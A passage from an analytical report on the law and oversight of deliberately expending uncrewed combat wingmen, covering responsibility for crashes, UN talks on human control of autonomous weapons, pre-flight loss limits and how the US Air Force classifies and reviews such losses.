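A Warrior that breaks off an attack with fuel for another 100 km can reach many possible crash sites, while one disabled by enemy fire may have no choice of where it crashes. Planners can reduce much of the danger by choosing sites before take-off. The proportionality rule may not apply to such a crash, or to an air force shooting down its own wingman over a town, because neither is clearly an act of violence against the adversary. The law still requires constant care and reasonable precautions.

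A crash in a neutral state creates a separate legal problem, because countries at war may not send military aircraft through neutral airspace. In March 2022, a Soviet-built Tu-141 drone flew out of the war zone in Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed in Zagreb. Russia and Ukraine both denied that it was theirs.

The state that launched a wingman would have few defences against a neutral government's claim for compensation. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow a plea of distress when someone breaks a rule to save lives, but a wingman has no crew to save. They also allow a plea of force majeure, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond the state's control, unless the state has assumed the risk. Sending an aircraft near a neutral border without enough fuel to reach a runway looks very much like assuming that risk. The neutral state could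 also keep the wreck and any secrets in it.

### Who is responsible

Suppose a commander permits a flight lead to crash up to two uncrewed wingmen into enemy radars in a defined area before noon. The flight lead orders one into a radar on a hill. The software misidentifies a civilian weather radar as the target, and the crash kills six people.

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and it may owe compensation if the attack broke the law. Individual guilt depends on what each person knew and did. The commander is responsible for setting the limits and might be at fault for approving an area full of civilian radars. The flight lead is responsible for verifying the target and for stopping the attack if the error became visible in time. The engineers who wrote the software are usually too far removed from the attack to be criminally liable,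 but an engineer who knew that it confused civilian and military radars and hid the fault might be.

An honest mistake is not normally a war crime, which generally requires intent or knowledge, or in some legal systems recklessness. If everyone involved was reasonably careful, six people could die without anyone being guilty. The same can happen when a guided missile malfunctions. Splitting the decision between the commander and the flight lead makes this outcome more likely, because each may rely on the other to check for civilian radars.

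Khachatryan compares the pilot's supervision of a wingman to "effective control", a standard from the rule that holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The comparison helps explain why a pilot should monitor the aircraft, but it would not be enough for a conviction. The rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have to prove that the pilot or commander personally did something wrong, such as ignoring a warning or setting limits that no careful officer would have set.

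### The talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have been discussing similar questions at the United Nations. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed draft wording that bars anyone from transferring responsibility to a machine. On 21 November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years.

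The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons after some countries objected to the word "negotiate", The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. Government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate it, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

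An expert group had already agreed on a set of elements for such an instrument on 4 September. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said they included a requirement for "control and human judgment". Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, so earlier drafts don't reliably show the final wording. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, had said in August that a binding treaty would need several further elements.

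Governments also disagree about what control means. Greece accepted the phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said in another United Nations session that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control, while Austria insisted that humans always remain in control.

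Under Turkey's reading, a wingman that had lost its link could probably still search for a radar and crash into it, provided that people had set the area, time and type of target. Austria's position might rule this out. The Geneva decision leaves this difference unresolved. An instrument on lethal weapons would probably not cover an unarmed decoy, no matter how much freedom its software had to sacrifice the aircraft.

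American and Chinese statements that month used broader language. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

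Taken literally, "military decisions" would include a decision to lose an aircraft without attacking anything, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover such decisions. The word "always" could rule out letting a wingman continue its mission after losing its link. But the published accounts do not specify whether setting a wingman's limits before take-off counts as human control, or whether the person in control should be a pilot or a commander.

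## How the decision is limited beforehand and reviewed afterwards

An air force can supervise the decision to sacrifice an uncrewed wingman at three stages. Before take-off, commanders limit which aircraft a pilot may give up, for what purpose and on whose authority. During the flight, other people may see the order and cancel it. Afterwards, reviewers compare what the pilot did with what the pilot knew at the time. The US Air Force has published rules relevant to the last stage, although it wrote them before any CCA had flown. It has also drafted manuals that may cover the first two stages, but has not released them.

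### Limits set before take-off

A limit that allows the loss of up to two wingmen, but none with a secret sensor, is easier to apply if the order lists the aircraft that may be lost by tail number. Engineers could also load the list into the flight autonomy software, so that it accepts a one-way order only for those aircraft.

The commander also has to decide which losses count towards the limit. Suppose a flight lead may sacrifice two of four wingmen, and the enemy shoots down two that were supposed to come home. If those losses count, the flight lead can't use a third wingman to draw a missile away from a crewed fighter, but if they don't, the formation could lose all four without exceeding the limit. One compromise would be to count every loss but let the flight lead exceed the limit to save a crew and explain the decision afterwards.

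In the US Air Force, some of these limits would probably go into mission orders and others into the aircraft's operating manuals. Search wrote in September 2026 that Air Combat Command had drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals, and that Air Force headquarters was changing its flying rules to accommodate such aircraft. Manuals for other types usually come in three volumes, covering training, crew evaluation and operating procedures. The third volume for the T-7 trainer, for example, sets standard procedures for its crews in Air Education and Training Command. If the CCA drafts follow this pattern, a rule on one-way missions would belong in the third volume, as an operating procedure like the MQ-9's rule on bingo fuel.

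### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is meant to work out how to use CCAs within two to three years, a process that has traditionally taken the Air Force 10 to 15. The unit began in 2023 as a detachment of the 53rd Wing, which raised it to squadron level in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’*. Cantwell reports that the unit trains the mission autonomy much as it would a student pilot, starting with holding position and avoiding traffic. It is also studying what an "autonomous fighter squadron" would look like and which specialists it would need.

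The unit's public exercises have mostly involved aircraft that return. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the unit flew the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in spring 2026 to inform tactics and procedures. In July it moved to Creech, where it practised servicing, refuelling, loading inert missiles and relaunching, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Independent testers collected data there, and MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* quotes their commander as saying such exercises could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". The announcements don't mention tactics for giving up an aircraft.

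### A manual for supervising any autonomous aircraft

Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft using the same kind of autonomy, whether the operator sits in a fighter, a tanker or a ground station. He does not think manuals for individual aircraft are enough, partly because of the wrong turn in his test flight. Air Force headquarters already owns similar manuals for flight testing and patient evacuation, which cover many types of aircraft.

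The manual would grade risk by how hard a task is for the software, since a task that is easy for a pilot may be hard for software. It would express that risk as a probability, which would be higher when the operator has little time to give commands. It would also set out the operator's responsibility for the aircraft's behaviour as conditions change. The Air Force could pass on what operators learned about the software to every fleet without amending each aircraft's manual.

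He rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft, but he thinks the people who fight with the aircraft should work out what is valuable. Aircraft manuals could tell crews to expect the unexpected, but that is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but a department-wide policy is the wrong place for detailed limits on parts of a system.

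His objections to the second and third are convincing. The first works for tactics but not for losses, because a squadron cannot know how many wingmen the rest of the force will need next week. Someone senior has to set the limit on losses, even if operators write everything else. Search doesn't discuss who may accept a loss, but he points out that manuals organized around a mission can authorize risks that aircraft manuals do not. A common manual could therefore define the terms of a one-way order for all types and leave the number of aircraft to the commander.

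### Notice, cancellation and silence

During the flight, telling people about a one-way order is much easier than asking their permission. The wingman's software could notify the flight lead, the air battle manager and headquarters as soon as it accepts the order, without any work from the pilot. Any of them who knew of a reason to stop, such as a friendly patrol near the target, could then speak up.

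Cancellation needs more care. Recalling a wingman before it passes the point of no return probably saves an aircraft, but recalling one that is shielding a fighter may kill the pilot, because headquarters staff may not have seen the missile threatening the fighter. A sensible rule would let headquarters cancel long one-way flights and crashes into targets, but not a manoeuvre already under way to protect a crew.

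The rules also have to cover requests that nobody answers even though the link works. According to *Search*, an operator landing a drone with a joystick can manage one, while an operator supervising patrols in fixed areas might manage hundreds. The staff officer who approves losses can also handle only a limited number of requests. If each request takes a minute and ten formations ask at once, the last waits ten minutes for an answer. If all their wingmen have five minutes of circling left, half would reach the point of no return before the officer answered.

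The order should state what happens if a request to sacrifice the wingman gets no answer. For a crash into a target or a flight past the point of no return, no answer should count as a refusal, and the wingman should turn for home while it still can. If the wingman is protecting a crew, the decision should stay with the pilot.

### Combat loss, mishap or neither

Under American rules, the classification of a loss depends on whether anyone intended it and whether an enemy caused it. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction last amended in 2019, defines a mishap as an unplanned event that causes damage, injury or illness, and excludes events with an intended outcome. A separate exemption covers damage by direct enemy action, usually called a combat loss. It also covers damage from manoeuvres made in response to hostile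 fire or "a perceived hostile threat".

The class of a mishap depends largely on the cost of the damage. The instruction lists a threshold of $2 million for Class A, the most serious, but the Pentagon raised the thresholds, effective October 2019, to $2.5 million for Class A, $600,000 for Class B, $60,000 for Class C and $25,000 for Class D. The instruction's glossary contradicts itself about drones, because one entry makes the destruction of any large drone a Class A mishap, while another does so only if the loss meets the cost or injury threshold. The contradiction would have mattered for a $2 million Valkyrie, but a $25 million CCA exceeds the cost threshold, so its destruction is a Class A mishap under either entry.

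A Class A mishap leads to a safety investigation, and the loss of an aircraft also requires a legal one, even if the only damage is to government property. If the aircraft's own systems were involved, the programme office must also analyse the hazards. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) explains that safety investigations are meant to prevent future mishaps and that legal investigations serve every other purpose. Commanders may not use a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation.

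These procedures suit an unexplained loss. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that flight tests stopped after the YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, while ground testing continued. Stopping flights would make no sense if a commander had deliberately given up an aircraft.

An Air Force instruction exempts the loss of a drone from mishap reporting if it results from a "deliberative risk-acceptance decision by an appropriate command authority" to fly where operational needs outweigh the risk of losing the aircraft. The command's safety office must still e-mail the Air Force's chief of safety with the date, the location if available, the aircraft's identifier, a short narrative and the name of whoever accepted the risk. The Department of the Air Force (2023) kept these rules in a version of the instruction for Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers.

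| How the force loses the wingman | Probable classification | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot fails on a training flight | Class A mishap | Safety and legal investigations |
| The pilot forgets the fuel while the wingman circles | Class A mishap | Safety and legal investigations |
| The enemy shoots it down on a mission whose risk a commander accepted | Enemy action and accepted risk | E-mail |
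| A commander sends it past the point of no return | Intended outcome, so not a mishap | Probably the e-mail |
| The engine fails on a mission whose risk a commander accepted | Unclear | E-mail or full investigations |
| A friendly fighter destroys it to keep it from the enemy | Not a mishap, and not friendly fire, which must be accidental or mistaken | No specific inquiry, unless the e-mail rule applies |

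The paragraph on accepted risk is the closest thing in the public rules to authority to expend a wingman, but it does not settle the main question of whether a fighter pilot can be an "appropriate command authority". A pilot who gives up a wingman without permission intends the loss, so the Pentagon's definition suggests that no mishap occurred. The Air Force's exception for accepted risk would not apply, though, because nobody entitled to accept the risk had done so. Its wording also fits a commander who accepts danger better than one who rules out return, which makes the loss certain.

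An engine failure over defended territory is harder still. If the commander accepted only the danger from missiles, the failure is an ordinary accident, and treating it as an accepted risk could hide from engineers a defect that affects the whole fleet. The exemption for perceived threats raises a similar problem, because software might detect a missile that does not exist and fly the wingman into the ground while avoiding it. The rules do not specify whether a detection by software counts as a perceived threat.

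The Air Force requires an investigation of each loss to establish whether it qualifies for one of the Pentagon's exemptions. Because the investigation settles only that question, a loss can be correctly exempted even if the decision behind it was poor.

### What a review record would contain

The five items in the e-mail show who accepted the risk but give a reviewer little basis for judging whether it was worth taking. A fuller record would include what the pilot saw when giving the order. The invented example below reuses the earlier case of a $25 million wingman, a $100 million target and a 70 per cent chance of getting home. In that case, a one-way flight has to raise the chance of success by at least 17.5 percentage points.

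| Entry | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Attack the radar, then come down in an empty valley | The same |
| Authority | Flight lead, one named aircraft, until noon | The same |
| Time of order | 10:42 | 11:20 |
| Fuel margin before the point of no return | Three minutes | Nine minutes |
| Link state | Wingman in contact, headquarters silent for 11 minutes | Both in contact |
| Alternative shown | Return flight, 50 per cent chance of success | Return flight, 70 per cent chance of success |
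| Expected chance if one-way | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Expected gain | 30 points | 10 points |
| Result | Radar had moved, attack failed, aircraft lost | Radar destroyed, aircraft lost |

A reviewer who saw only the results would have praised the pilot of Flight B, even though the pilot of Flight A made the better decision. On Flight A, the pilot gave up $17.5 million in expected aircraft value for $30 million in expected mission value. That was a good decision, although the attack, which had an 80 per cent chance of success, failed. Flight B turned out well, but the decision was bad because the pilot gave up the same $17.5 million for only $10 million. The pilot also had nine minutes and a working link, which was enough to ask headquarters.

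Reviewers can also use the record to separate the pilot's mistakes from the software's. If the display showed 80 per cent when the true chance was 40, the pilot acted reasonably on a bad estimate. Reviewers need more than one flight to detect that error. If the software gave each of 20 flights an 80 per cent chance and only eight succeeded, luck would be a very poor explanation, because a correct estimate would produce a result that bad only about once in 10,000 times.

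The fighter or headquarters has to store the record, because the wingman's copy will usually be lost with the aircraft. The record should preserve what the screen showed, including any warning the pilot had hidden. The reviewers should come from outside the chain of command that approved the loss. The Air Force already bars people involved in a mishap, and their immediate supervisors, from the board that gathers the first evidence. It also bars contractors, which would exclude the company whose software recommended the flight.

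### Hoarding and waste

Pilots will adjust their decisions to the review they expect. A pilot who fears blame for any loss, and minds that blame as much as losing the aircraft, would require a gain of 35 points instead of 17.5 and so refuse Flight A, which is a good use of the aircraft. A pilot who never has to explain anything may give no weight to losing the wingman and order Flight B for a gain of ten points, or another flight for a gain of two.

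After accidents, air forces protect what people tell safety investigators so that crews will admit mistakes. Department of Defense rules on aviation hazards call for a climate in which people report hazards and solve problems "without fear of adverse action". But this protection may not cover a pilot who gave up a wingman on purpose. The Air Force treats mishap investigations as privileged, which restricts their use outside safety work. It classes planned damage that is not a mishap as an "incident", and incident reports are not privileged.

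One remedy would be to review judgement separately from discipline, and to open a disciplinary case only for misconduct such as exceeding the authority or falsifying the record. Judging by the automation-bias study of airline pilots, fear of review is also unlikely to make pilots check the software more carefully.

### Reviewing every loss or only some

One objection to investigating every loss is that the Air Force buys cheap aircraft so that losing one will not be a major event, and an inquiry would make it one. If a five-person board spent 30 working days on each loss, a force losing 20 aircraft a day would create 3,000 person-days of investigation for each day of fighting. Pilots would also learn that the service did not really consider the aircraft attritable.

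The objection rules out full investigations, but not records, which software can compile automatically. Officers could then read a random sample and look for patterns in the rest. The Air Force already has a suitable procedure, the aggregate safety study, which looks for a common cause behind two or more similar events, such as repeated failures of one aircraft system. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) recommends analysing trends and root causes in near misses and having leaders review the data at regular meetings. It also suggests discussing disciplinary procedures at those meetings, but doing this in reviews of wingman losses could bring back the fear of blame.

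The U.S. Air Force also has a programme that analyses trends in flight data, and new aircraft must support it unless a cost-benefit analysis shows that this is unaffordable. A cheap wingman is a likely candidate for that exception, but granting it would be a false economy because there is no pilot on board to report what went wrong.

Reviewing a random sample of losses will usually catch common errors but can miss rare ones. If 20 of 100 losses resulted from poor decisions, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If a software fault caused only two of the 100, a sample of that size would miss both about 64 per cent of the time. Reviewers should therefore examine every loss of certain kinds, including any crash into a target, any harm to civilians and any loss that nobody had authority to accept.

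The sample should also include wingmen that came home. Reviewers who study only lost aircraft will find wingmen that were wasted, but will miss flights where a pilot saved the wingman and lost the target or nearly lost a crew. Pilots who are questioned by the service only about the aircraft they lose will learn to bring wingmen back even when they should not.
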